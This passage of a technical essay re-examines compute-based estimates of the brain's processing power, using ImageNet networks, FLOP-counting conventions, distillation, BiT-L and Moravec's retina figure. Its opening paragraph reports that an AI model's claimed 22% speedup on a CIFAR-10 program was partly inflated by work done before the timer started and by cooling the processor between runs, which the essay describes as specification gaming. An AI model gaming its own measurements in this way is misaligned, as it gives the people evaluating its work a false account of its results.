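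The 2026 record also shows how to check such claims. Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes giving three AI models Hiverge's program and a large budget to improve it. Only Fable succeeded. Its main idea was to begin training on images shrunk from 32 pixels wide to 24, so that the early epochs need much less arithmetic. People had long done this on ImageNet but not in the CIFAR-10 contest. The timing program that the models used during the experiment measured a 22% improvement, but part of this came from doing preparatory work before the clock started and letting the processor cool down before each run. After Fulcrum removed these effects and ran the program 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%.

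Jordan's finished network processes six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each test image and averages its answers. This makes the answers more accurate, so the network can stop training earlier. If it processed each image only once, it would score 93.2% and miss the target. The record for low training compute therefore relies on a network that uses six times as much compute to classify each image, which matters especially for anyone using training records in a brain estimate.

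## Measuring the fall in running cost, the figure the estimate needs

The 44-fold fall is in training compute, so it doesn't belong in the formula for a functional estimate. Between AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0, the compute needed to run the network on one image only halved. The remaining factor of 22 came from training for fewer epochs.

Hernandez and Brown give this split for each network that set a new low for training compute:

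| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The reduction in FLOP per epoch is also the reduction in running compute, because the other terms in the formula are the same for every network. GoogLeNet's reduction factor of 0.38 means it uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet. It still took less compute to train, by a factor of 4.3, because it needed far fewer epochs. Dividing AlexNet's running compute by 4.3 would therefore underestimate GoogLeNet's by a factor of 11.

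### Why the cheapest network to train is not the cheapest to run

These per-epoch figures understate how far running compute has fallen at AlexNet's level of accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 matched AlexNet after 4 epochs and reaches 93.3% top-5 accuracy after a full training run, but it uses 0.39 billion FLOP per image at either stage. A much smaller network, trained for longer, can match AlexNet's accuracy with fewer FLOP per image.

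Hernandez and Brown therefore looked at running compute separately, in what they call a shallow investigation. They found that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet five years later with 18 times less running compute, a halving time of 15 months. EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50 three and a half years later with 10 times less, a halving time of 13 months.

The 18-fold figure comes from *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which describes a network built in several widths. The table above lists the full-width version, which uses 140 million FLOP per image. The 18-fold figure compares AlexNet with the half-width version, which uses 38 million FLOP per image, while AlexNet uses 720 million by the paper's count. The half-width version has a top-1 error of 41.6%, slightly better than AlexNet's 42.8%.

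Zhang and colleagues trained this small network for a long time, using 300,000 steps of 1,024 images each, or about 240 epochs. By the training formula in the previous section, that comes to 3.5e16 FLOP, about 8 times less than AlexNet. Running the narrow ShuffleNet took 18 times less compute than running AlexNet, so the reduction was larger for running than for training. The reverse was true of EfficientNet-B0, which took 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train but only half as much to run.

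Hernandez and Brown suggest that training compute and running compute might fall at similar rates. This is plausible because all their halving times for ImageNet lie between 13 and 17 months, but they have only two pairs of networks for running compute. Even if the rates are the same, a training figure can't stand in for the running compute of any particular network.

### Running compute by network and year

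The table below gives the compute each network uses to classify one image, measured in multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The figures for AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for ResNet, Inception and EfficientNet from Tan and Le. The last three rows come from *MobileNetV4* (Qin, Leichner and colleagues, 2024), which compares recent networks for phones. The top-5 scores for AlexNet and GoogLeNet come from Hernandez and Brown. A dash means the source gives only top-1 accuracy.

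| Network | Year | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multiply-adds per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 57.2% | 79.1% | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 71.5% | – | 15.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 68.7% | 89.9% | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76.0% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 77.8% | 93.8% | 11 |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 78.8% | 94.4% | 5.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 2016 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 13 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 70.6% | – | 0.57 |
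| ShuffleNet, half width | 2017 | 58.4% | – | 0.038 |
| ShuffleNet, double width | 2017 | 73.7% | – | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 77.1% | 93.3% | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 79.1% | 94.4% | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 2019 | 80.1% | 94.9% | 1.0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 2023 | 79.4% | – | 0.5 |
| MobileNetV4-Conv-M | 2024 | 79.9% | – | 1.0 |
| MobileNetV4-Hybrid-M | 2024 | 80.7% | – | 1.2 |

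The compute needed to run a network rose at first. VGG-16 uses 21 times as much as AlexNet because its designers wanted accuracy. GoogLeNet came out in the same year and scored only 2.8 points lower with a tenth of VGG's compute. According to *Ristretto* (2016), GoogLeNet's designers had set a limit of 1.5 billion multiply-adds. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) explains that they wanted it to run on devices with limited computing power. They saved arithmetic by first reducing the number of channels with a layer that needs little compute and processes one point of the image at a time, and then applying larger filters that need more.

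ResNet-50 does something similar. Each of its blocks takes *c* channels, reduces them to *m*, applies a filter three points wide and three high, and then restores the original number. ShuffleNet's blocks also divide the channels into *g* groups for the reducing and restoring steps, and apply the filter to each channel separately. At each point of the image, the two designs need

$$\text{ResNet: } 2cm + 9m^2 \qquad\qquad \text{ShuffleNet: } \frac{2cm}{g} + 9m$$

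multiply-adds. With 400 channels reduced to 100, and 4 groups, this is 170,000 for ResNet and 20,900 for ShuffleNet, about 8 times less.

A block that leaves out so many connections can also represent less, so the saved computation is only useful if the designer uses it for something else. Zhang and colleagues used it to add channels. They built networks from both kinds of block with the same limit of 38 million multiply-adds, and the ShuffleNet version had 576 channels in its last stage, while the ResNet version had 192. The ShuffleNet version's top-1 error was 41.6%, compared with 48.8% for the ResNet version.

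We can also hold compute fixed and see how much accuracy rises. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* lists networks that use about as much compute per image as AlexNet. Their top-1 accuracy rose from 56.5% in 2012 to 70.6% in 2017, 74.7% in 2018 and 79.1% in 2019. By 2019, a network nearly as accurate as a trained person needed about as much compute as AlexNet.

Over the same years, the compute needed to run the most accurate networks rose. The best network of 2021 in that study scored 90.2% and used over 700 times as much compute per image as AlexNet. Someone who always based their estimate on the most accurate network available would conclude that recognising objects takes more compute every year.

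### The fall at human-level accuracy

The closest match at the human score of 94.9% is between Inception-v4 (February 2016), which scores 95.0%, and EfficientNet-B2, which scores 94.9%. Between them, running compute fell from 13 billion multiply-adds to 1.0 billion in a little over three years, halving about every 11 months. Inception-v3 and EfficientNet-B1 both score 94.4%, and running compute fell 8-fold between them, halving about every 14 months.

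Tan and Le also report a 16-fold reduction in compute from ResNet-152 to EfficientNet-B1. But Inception-v3 is about as old as ResNet-152 and was more accurate with half the compute. A measure of progress should start from the network that needed the least compute to reach the score at the time, so 8-fold is the fairer figure.

The fall also looks different if we start with the first systems to reach human level. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports a top-5 error of 4.49% for ResNet-152, better than the human 5.1%. The network uses 11.3 billion multiply-adds to process an image once, but the 4.49% came from running it on each image at five sizes, from 224 to 640 pixels on the shorter side, and averaging the results. When it processes each image only once, the error is 6.2%.

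If compute grows in proportion to image area, processing an image at all five sizes takes at least 18 times as much compute as one standard view. On that assumption, ResNet-152 used about 200 billion multiply-adds per image to beat the human score. ResNet-50, tested in the same way, used about 70 billion and had an error of 5.25%. Measured from ResNet-50, the compute needed for roughly human accuracy fell about 70-fold by 2019. Most of that fall came within a few months, when Inception-v4 reached the same level from a single view of each image.

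That first drop is weak evidence about methods, because He and colleagues were trying to win a contest and had no reason to save compute. Their winning entry combined six networks. But an estimator looking for a 2015 figure would have to choose between about 70 billion for a nearly human-level system and 11 billion for one that fell short of that level.

The same problem affects AlexNet. Its original paper gives a top-1 accuracy of about 63%, higher than the 57.2% in the table, partly because AlexNet averaged ten predictions for each image. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* uses only single-view scores for this reason. In other papers, "10-crop", "multi-scale" or "ensemble" beside an accuracy is a sign that the listed compute needs multiplying.

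The accuracy threshold matters as much for running compute as for training compute. EfficientNet-B7 reaches 97.0% top-5 accuracy with 37 billion multiply-adds, which is 2.1 percentage points more than EfficientNet-B2 for 37 times the compute.

### Multiply-adds, FLOP and image size

Chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations, while papers on image recognition usually count it as one but still call it a FLOP. The figure a paper gives for ResNet-50, a well-known network, shows which convention it uses. A figure of about 4 billion FLOPs counts each multiply-add as one operation, and a figure of about 8 billion counts the multiplication and addition separately.

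Combining Tan and Le's figure of 4.1 billion for ResNet-50 with the 0.78 billion for EfficientNet-B0 from *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, which counts multiplications and additions separately, would make the fall appear 5-fold instead of 10-fold. Swapping the sources would make it appear almost 20-fold. At a halving time of about a year, this mistake removes or adds about a year of progress.

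Hernandez and Brown give their per-image figures in gigaflops, but the numbers match the multiply-add counts in other papers. Chip makers count each multiply-add as two operations, and by that convention training AlexNet took about 5.3e17 FLOP, not 2.7e17. The 44-fold ratio doesn't change, because all the training totals double. Carlsmith's figure of 1e9 FLOP per image for EfficientNet-B2 also counts multiply-adds, so the figure to compare with a chip's rated speed is 2e9.

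Published counts for the same network can differ even when papers use the same convention. ResNet-50 is listed at 3.8, 3.86 and 4.1 billion operations in three of these papers, and GoogLeNet at 1.5 and 2.0 billion in two. A difference of a third between two networks from different papers may therefore not reflect a real difference in computation.

Image size has a larger effect. When Tan and Le doubled the width and height of MobileNet's input images, its compute rose from 0.6 to 2.2 billion multiply-adds. If a paper tests a network at several sizes, the estimator has to use accuracy and compute figures measured at the same size.

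### Progress since 2019

Since EfficientNet, the fall has slowed down a great deal. The networks that Qin and colleagues compare include the EfficientViT family from 2023, which combines ordinary image filters with a cheap form of attention, the method by which transformers relate distant parts of their input. These are the closest matches in top-1 accuracy between the two families, with compute in billions of multiply-adds:

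| Top-1 accuracy | EfficientNet (2019) | EfficientViT (2023) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 79% | B1: 0.70 | B1: 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| About 83% | B4: 4.2 | B2: 2.1 | 2-fold |
| About 83.5% | B5: 9.9 | B3: 4.0 | 2.5-fold |

If compute had kept halving every 11 to 14 months, the rate measured before 2019, it would have fallen between 11-fold and 20-fold in those four years. MobileNetV4-Conv-M, from 2024, shows no improvement by this measure. It scores 79.9% with 1.0 billion multiply-adds, almost the same as EfficientNet-B2 in 2019.

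Qin and colleagues also retrained some older networks with modern methods, to separate the effect of better design from that of better training. Retraining raised MobileNet v1's accuracy from 70.6% to 74.0% with no change in running compute. The smallest MobileNetV4 scores 73.8% with about a third of the compute, so seven years of better design cut the compute needed for roughly this accuracy about threefold.

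For networks that learn only from ImageNet's own labelled images, progress was clearly slower from 2019 to 2024 than before 2019. The evidence stops in 2024, and a network that needs less computation to run may well have appeared since.

### Distillation and extra training images

Designers can also make a network more accurate without changing the compute needed to run it, by training it more extensively. They can train a small network to imitate the answers of a large one, which is called distillation, or train on more images. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* gives an early example from 2019. With extra images, the design of EfficientNet-B1 scored 81.5% instead of 79.1%, still using 0.70 billion multiply-adds. Without extra images, EfficientNet-B3 needed 1.8 billion to reach 81.6%.

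Qin and colleagues used both methods. Their teacher was EfficientNet-L2, a very large network, and they added 130 million images from a private Google collection to the usual 1.28 million. MobileNetV4-Conv-M then scored 82.7%, up from 79.9%, with the same 1.0 billion multiply-adds. EfficientNet-B4 needs 4.2 billion for about the same score, so with distillation the computation needed fell about 4-fold from 2019 to 2024. It halved about every two and a half years, still much more slowly than before 2019.

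The savings are largest for the most accurate networks. After distillation and pretraining on the private collection, MobileNetV4-Hybrid-L reached 87% accuracy, half a percentage point below its teacher, and used 39 times fewer multiply-adds than the teacher did. At that level of accuracy, running compute may have kept falling about as fast as before.

Much of the computation has moved from running the network to training it. For another of their networks, Qin and colleagues lengthened distillation from 400 to 2,000 epochs and gained one percentage point of accuracy. Distillation also requires training the teacher network and running it on the training images. The student's running compute includes none of this.

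A functional estimate can legitimately use the compute of a distilled network, because the network needs only that much to do the task. But the estimator should say that the network had a teacher or extra data, and shouldn't attribute its whole advantage over an older network that had neither to better design.

The least computation needed for human-level accuracy therefore depends on what training we allow. Recent papers often leave out top-5 accuracy, but 80% top-1 is a reasonable substitute, since older networks that score 80% on top-1 score about 95% on top-5. Trained on ImageNet alone, EfficientNet-B2 and the MobileNetV4 networks reach 80% with 1.0 to 1.2 billion multiply-adds, and EfficientViT-B1 comes within a point of it with 0.5 billion. Trained on extra images as well, the 2019 network with EfficientNet-B1's design passes 80% with 0.70 billion. Interpolating between the two smallest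 distilled MobileNetV4 networks gives about 0.55 billion, though nobody trained a network of that size. A fair range as of 2024 is 0.5 to 1 billion multiply-adds per image, or 1 to 2 billion FLOP, counting each multiply-add as two operations, as chip makers do.

### When fewer operations take longer

EfficientNet-B1 needs 16 times fewer multiply-adds than ResNet-152, but Tan and Le found it only 5.7 times faster on an ordinary processor. The narrow version of ShuffleNet needs 18 times fewer multiply-adds than AlexNet and ran about 13 times faster on a phone. EfficientViT-B1 needs half the operations of MobileNetV4-Conv-M but took twice as long on both an iPhone 13 and the main processor of a Samsung S23.

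The reason is that a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. Qin and colleagues estimate the time for each layer of a network as

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{multiply-adds}}{\text{chip's peak rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory speed}}\right)$$

and add up the layers. The designs that save the most arithmetic do little work on each number they fetch. On a fast chip the second term is then the larger one, and the arithmetic units wait for data.

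In *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lavin (2024) measured how much of a graphics processor's peak speed different networks use. EfficientNet used 5% to 8%. ConvNeXt, a later design with more operations, used up to 35%, so it was faster at the same accuracy. Early networks used filters three or more points wide, which suited the hardware much better, and even a simple program could run them at 96% of peak.

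EfficientNet-B2 needs 2e10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second. At 5% to 8% efficiency, running it at that speed would take a chip rated at 2.5e11 to 4e11 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out this efficiency factor.

The standard count can also be too high for older networks. Lavin describes programs that compute the usual three-by-three filters with less arithmetic than the textbook method, so their apparent speed, based on the standard count, exceeds the chip's peak. VGG and ResNet use many of these filters. Part of the measured fall from them to EfficientNet might disappear if we counted only the operations a chip performs.

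Pruning and low precision distort the operation count in opposite directions. Pruning lowers the count by removing the least useful connections from a finished network. But the remaining connections are scattered, so the chip has to fetch data in an irregular pattern. Qin and colleagues point out that pruned networks do much better in the formula above than on a real device. A large reduction in operations without a similar gain in speed is a sign of this problem.

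Low precision means storing each number with fewer digits, which lets the chip do each operation with less time or energy. *Ristretto* notes that neural networks tolerate the rounding errors fairly well. The number of operations stays the same, so a FLOP count does not capture this saving. Hernandez and Brown give this as one reason why their figures may understate progress. To convert a network's FLOP into a number of chips, an estimator should use the chip's speed at the precision the network runs at.

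### Why the fall slowed

The mismatch between operation counts and running time may explain much of the slowdown after 2019. Tan and Le's automated search penalised operations directly. Lavin recounts that engineers found such networks slower than older ones, and that researchers then began to search for the shortest running time instead. The networks they found were faster but often used more operations. Qin and colleagues likewise aimed for speed on many kinds of phone hardware, and acknowledge that EfficientViT reaches the same accuracy as their network with fewer multiply-adds.

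EfficientNet is therefore hard to beat on operation count, and few later designers have tried, so the lack of progress at 80% accuracy is only weak evidence that running compute is near a minimum. Lavin also built a network that used fewer operations than the earlier ones he compared it with and ran about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at equal accuracy, which suggests that designers could still reduce both operation count and running time. A new search for the fewest operations, using current designs and distillation, would be a much better test of how much further running compute can fall.

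## Recomputing the whole-brain figure for a given year

We can redo Carlsmith's estimate for any year in which we know how much compute a network needed to match the human score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the test, the score and the kind of training allowed, for example 94.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet after training on ImageNet's own labelled images.
2. Find the network that had reached this score with the least running compute by the end of the year in question. Count every view of the image that contributed to the score, and use one convention for counting operations.
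3. Keep the number of images per second, the brain share and the correction factor the same as for every other year.
4. Put the network's running compute into the formula from the first section.
5. Label the result with the year, the network and the correction factor.

A better count of neurons in the visual cortex would justify changing the brain share. But the estimator would then have to use the new share for every year, or the revision would look like progress in software.

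The label should give the year of the network, not the year of the calculation. Carlsmith based his 2020 estimate on a network from 2019, so the estimate's label would be "1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s (2019, EfficientNet-B2, correction factor 100)".

### Carlsmith's middle case from 2015 to 2024

Carlsmith's middle-case assumptions amount to multiplying the compute needed to run the network by one million for the low estimate and ten million for the high one. This gives 1e16 to 1e17 FLOP/s with ResNet-152 and 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s with EfficientNet-B2 (see the first section).

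These two networks are not quite comparable. ResNet-152 scores 93.8% when run once on each image, so it makes about a fifth more errors than EfficientNet-B2 and doesn't reach the human score. We can either require the human score or accept any network within about a percentage point of it. Either rule is reasonable, given how many of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but we have to apply the same rule to every year.

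The table gives the middle case under both rules and lists each network's multiply-adds per image in billions. The comparison uses top-1 accuracy for the networks from 2023 and 2024, and EfficientNet-B2 scores 80.1% on that measure.

| Year | At the human score | Whole-brain FLOP/s | Within about a point | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ResNet-50 at five image sizes: 70 | 7e16–7e17 | Inception-v3: 5.7 | 6e15–6e16 |
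| 2016 | Inception-v4: 13 | 1e16–1e17 | Inception-v3: 5.7 | 6e15–6e16 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B2: 1.0 | 1e15–1e16 | EfficientNet-B1: 0.70 | 7e14–7e15 |
| 2024 | MobileNetV4-Conv-M: 1.0 | 1e15–1e16 | EfficientViT-B1 (2023): 0.5 | 5e14–5e15 |

The choice of rule matters most in 2015, when it changes the estimate by a factor of 12. By 2019 the difference is less than a factor of two. Under both rules, the estimate falls a lot before 2019 and very little afterwards.

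Allowing extra training images would slightly lower the human-score figures in the last two rows, to 7e14–7e15 FLOP/s for 2019 and roughly 5.5e14–5.5e15 for 2024.

All these figures count a multiply-add as one operation, as Carlsmith's does.

The two ends of each range differ by a factor of ten because nobody knows the brain share. The change from 2016 to 2019 is about as large as that uncertainty, and the change since 2019 is much smaller. We can see the later change only because the brain share is the same in every row. If two people made independent estimates for 2019 and 2024, the difference between them would probably reflect their guesses about the brain share more than changes in software.

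### Extending the estimate to 2026

The 2024 figures are about two and a half years old, and recent papers on small networks don't make them easy to update, because many compare running times. *GmNet* (2025), for example, times small image classifiers on an A100 graphics processor and an iPhone 14. One of them runs twice as fast on the A100 as RepViT-M1.5, another small network. This result can't fill a row in the table, because a faster network doesn't always use fewer operations, as the EfficientNet designs showed.

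Some evidence also suggests that researchers still work with the older designs. *Beyond ImageNet* (2025) tests how well eleven kinds of small network, including MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, carry over to other image datasets. The versions of EfficientNet it tests average 0.54 billion FLOP per image.

An estimator who needs a 2026 figure can extrapolate from the 2024 range of 0.5 to 1 billion multiply-adds. If running compute has kept halving every two and a half years, as it did for distilled networks between 2019 and 2024, the 2026 range is 0.25 to 0.5 billion, and the middle case is 2.5e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s. If it went back to halving every year, the range is 0.09 to 0.18 billion, and the middle case is 9e13 to 2e15 FLOP/s. Either result should be labeled "extrapolated", because neither range comes from an actual network. The slower rate seems the better guess, since few designers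 now aim for a low operation count.

### Using the most accurate network instead

The second step of the procedure is to find the network that needs the least compute. Using the best-performing network available instead makes the estimate rise over time rather than fall.

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* does this with CoAtNet-7. The CoAtNet networks date from 2021, when one of them held the ImageNet record with a top-1 accuracy of 90.88%, according to the newsletter *September 2021 News* (2021). The post's whole calculation is

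$$\frac{86 \times 10^{9}\ \text{neurons in the brain}}{280 \times 10^{6}\ \text{neurons in V1}} \times 2.6 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP per image} \times 10\ \text{images per second} = 8 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The next table shows the same formula's results for EfficientNet-B2 and earlier networks. The figure for BiT-L, a very large network from 2019, is derived later.

| Year | Least compute at about the human score | Whole-brain FLOP/s | A network at or near the record | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
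|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ResNet-50 at five image sizes | 2e14 | ResNet-152 at five image sizes | 6e14 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B2 | 3e12 | BiT-L | 2.5e15 |
| 2021 | EfficientNet-B2 | 3e12 | CoAtNet-7 | 8e15 |

The gap between the two approaches grows from a factor of three in 2015 to a factor of 2,600 in 2021. It is small in 2015 because only the best networks had reached the human score by then. The right-hand column mostly measures how much compute designers were willing to use to set a record.

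The post's choice of brain share matters much less. Its author chose V1 over the whole visual cortex to be conservative, and measured V1's share of the brain by neuron count. By the post's figures, V1 makes up about 1% of the brain's volume, so using volume instead would have lowered the result by a factor of three, to 2.6e15.

The post also estimates the compute needed for learning, by spreading the 2e23 FLOP used to train CoAtNet-7 over 18 years of human life and scaling up in the same way. The published result is 5e16 FLOP/s, although the numbers in the formula multiply out to about 1e17. This estimate shouldn't be mixed with the figures for running the brain.

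A record network could still be the right choice if the estimator had reason to think people match it. CoAtNet-7 may well be closer than EfficientNet-B2 to what human vision can do on unfamiliar images. But then the estimator should change the test and find the network that passes the new test with the least compute. Carlsmith's correction factor is partly an attempt to do this.

### Where the factor of 100 comes from

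The procedure keeps the correction factor fixed. This is a problem for Carlsmith's middle case, because his factor of 100 is roughly the compute needed to run BiT-L divided by the compute needed to run EfficientNet-B2.

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, trained the network BiT-L on about 300 million images from a private Google collection and then adapted it to other tasks. They also tested it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects seen from odd angles and in unusual places, using the 113 of its 313 categories that overlap with ImageNet's. BiT-L's top-5 accuracy was 80.0%, almost 25 percentage points better than the previous best. Carlsmith used the compute of such a network as a stand-in for the compute needed to recognise objects outside ImageNet nearly as well as people do.

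If *c* is the running compute of the small network and *b* is that of BiT-L, the middle case is

$$\text{whole-brain FLOP/s} = \frac{c \times 10 \times (b/c)}{\text{brain share}} = \frac{10\,b}{\text{brain share}}$$

The small network's compute cancels out of the whole-brain estimate. If someone halves the compute needed to reach 94.9% on ImageNet, BiT-L uses 200 times as much compute as the small network instead of 100 times, and the estimate doesn't change.

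The same is true of older networks. BiT-L needs about 16 times as much compute as ResNet-152 on images of the same size. If Carlsmith had started from ResNet-152 and used BiT-L to set the correction factor, he would have multiplied by 16 and reached the same answer as from EfficientNet-B2. The middle-case estimates from the two networks differ tenfold only if the factor stays at 100 for both.

Using a fixed factor therefore assumes that the compute needed to generalise as well as BiT-L falls at the same rate as the compute needed to do well on ImageNet. This could be true, since many of the same methods help with both. But the table for 2015 to 2024 contains only ImageNet scores, so it provides no evidence for this.

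Carlsmith's low case includes a factor of 10 for the finer input from the eye, because about a million cells carry signals from the retina to the brain, while a typical network takes in about 150,000 numbers per image. Compute grows roughly in proportion to input size whichever network we choose, so a more efficient small network lowers this estimate. Replacing EfficientNet-B2 with EfficientViT-B1 reduces it from 1e13–1e14 FLOP/s to 5e12–5e13 FLOP/s. The factor should be smaller for a network that already takes larger images. The high case applies another factor of 10 on top of BiT-L, so it depends on BiT-L as much as the middle case does.

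### How much compute BiT-L uses

BiT-L sets the middle case, so its running compute needs more care than EfficientNet-B2's. Carlsmith works it out in a note, which is printed in full in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report. BiT-L has the same layout as ResNet-152, but every hidden layer is four times as wide. A layer's arithmetic grows with the number of its inputs times the number of its outputs, so making both four times larger takes about 16 times as much compute. ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP per image, which gives about 1.6e11 for BiT-L, and Carlsmith rounds this up to 2e11.

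That is 200 times EfficientNet-B2's compute, not 100, but Carlsmith says he rounds aggressively.

The size of the images matters more. The figure of 1e10 FLOP for ResNet-152 is for images 224 pixels wide and high. In the settings that Kolesnikov and colleagues give for their largest network, they adapted it on images of 480 by 480 pixels, which have 4.6 times the area. Carlsmith's note makes no allowance for this. If BiT-L processed the ObjectNet photographs at that size, it used about

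$$11 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \times \left(\frac{480}{224}\right)^2 \approx 8 \times 10^{11}$$

multiply-adds per image, which is 800 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. The middle case would then be 8e15 to 8e16 FLOP/s instead of 1e15 to 1e16.

Part of this increase overlaps with the low case's factor of 10. A colour image 480 pixels wide and high contains about 690,000 numbers, not far below the million cells that carry signals from the eye. An estimate based on BiT-L at this image size therefore already includes most of the computation for finer input, and multiplying by 10 to cover it would count that part twice.

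The higher figure also weakens Carlsmith's consistency check on the synapse-based range. That check relies on doubt that EfficientNet-B2 uses as little as 0.1% of the compute needed to meet a fully human standard. But EfficientNet-B2 uses only about 0.12% of BiT-L's compute at 480 pixels, and BiT-L still gets a fifth of the ObjectNet images wrong even with five guesses.

However, BiT-L, like CoAtNet-7, set a record, so it is a poor guide to the least compute the task requires. Kolesnikov and colleagues wanted a simple recipe that worked on many tasks. They used an ordinary ResNet design from several years earlier and made it very large.

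Their own results show that enlarging the network did little by itself to improve accuracy. When they trained the same enlarged network on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 95.65%, less than a percentage point above EfficientNet-B2. With the 300 million images, it was 98.46%. Both versions use the same compute per image, so the difference comes from the training. Basing a correction factor on BiT-L's size therefore attributes the improvement to running compute, when much of it came from the data.

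Kolesnikov and colleagues found that larger networks benefited more from that much data. Their smallest network, based on ResNet-50, could do worse when trained on the 300 million images than on a public collection of 14 million. They concluded that the best results on ObjectNet required both a larger network and more images. That was true of their training recipe in 2019, but distillation has since made small networks such as MobileNetV4-Conv-M much better at using extra images.

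### Matching BiT-L with less compute

To update the middle case properly, we need to know the least compute that now reaches 80% top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet's 113 shared categories. ImageNet results suggest that this amount has fallen substantially. BiT-L's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is 87.5%, and the distilled MobileNetV4-Hybrid-L reached 87% with 39 times less compute than its teacher. However, a distilled model can imitate its teacher on photographs like ImageNet's without matching it on objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side.

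Networks that learn from captioned photographs may be better candidates, since they don't depend on one collection's labels. They can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each category, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) presents a family of such networks for phones. The largest gains came from better teacher networks and from a new set of networks that write captions for the training images. One member, MobileCLIP2-S4, is as accurate on ImageNet as SigLIP-SO400M/14, which is twice its size. It is also more accurate than DFN ViT-L/14 and runs 2.5 times as fast.

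These savings are substantial at a high level of accuracy, but they are savings in size and time, measured on ImageNet, so we can't tell from them how many FLOP a network now needs to match BiT-L on ObjectNet.

Until someone measures that, the estimator has to work with scenarios. In the middle case, the brain share is unchanged and the whole-brain figure is 10,000 to 100,000 times the compute of the BiT-L-level network.

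| Assumption about matching BiT-L | Multiply-adds per image | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's factor of 100 | 1e11 | 1e15–1e16 |
| BiT-L itself, 224-pixel images | 1.8e11 | 2e15–2e16 |
| BiT-L itself, 480-pixel images | 8e11 | 8e15–8e16 |
| Halving every 2.5 years from 2019 to 2026 | 1.2e11 | 1e15–1e16 |
| A 39-fold saving through distillation | 2e10 | 2e14–2e15 |
| Halving every year from 2019 to 2026 | 6e9 | 6e13–6e14 |

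The last three rows start from BiT-L at 480 pixels and are guesses about a network that may not exist. If compute at this level has halved every two and a half years, the middle case for 2026 nearly matches the figure Carlsmith published in 2020, because seven years of progress have only offset his omission of the image size.

The faster scenarios can't continue indefinitely. A network that matches BiT-L on ObjectNet should also do well on ImageNet, so it can hardly need less compute than the most efficient network that reaches the human score on ImageNet. The correction factor therefore can't fall below 1. With EfficientViT-B1's 0.5 billion multiply-adds, the floor for the middle case is 5e12 to 5e13 FLOP/s until someone finds a more efficient ImageNet network.

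A researcher could replace these guesses with a measurement without training any networks. The trained *MobileCLIP2* networks are public, so the researcher could run them and other small networks on ObjectNet, count the operations, and note which one reaches 80% with the fewest. The whole-brain figure would then have a proper date. For now, an estimate of the middle case for 2026 should name both the small network that meets the ImageNet score and the network the correction factor is based on. If the estimate uses Carlsmith's factor, the second network is still BiT-L, from 2019, even if the first is more recent.

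## Adding the cost of what the benchmark leaves out

The compute needed to label ImageNet photographs falls over the years because the task stays the same. But a brain region does more than the task used to represent it, and estimates based on a more faithful task are usually higher. For the retina, switching to such a task raised the whole-brain estimate by a factor of 10,000 or more, far larger than any saving from better software described so far.

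### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million of its neurons, the ganglion cells, send its output to the brain through the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated each ganglion cell as reporting a difference in brightness, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion). Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion in a video image, and he took the retina to process about ten images per second:

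$$10^6\ \text{ganglion cells} \times 100\ \text{instructions} \times 10\ \text{images per second} = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second}$$

He estimated that the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at 1e14 instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters here.

Moravec had in mind efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons at once, not simulations of individual neurons. His figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, which he thought was probably too few to imitate a single cell.

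The retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that it also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. In *The Standard Model of the Retina*, Meister (2025) counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit. One type fires when an object moves differently from its background, but doesn't fire when the whole scene shifts, as it does with every eye movement.

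### Predicting the retina's signals

Researchers can train a neural network to predict when the ganglion cells will fire, instead of listing these functions and estimating the computation each one needs. A network that did this perfectly would cover everything the retina sends to the brain, including the output of functions nobody has identified yet.

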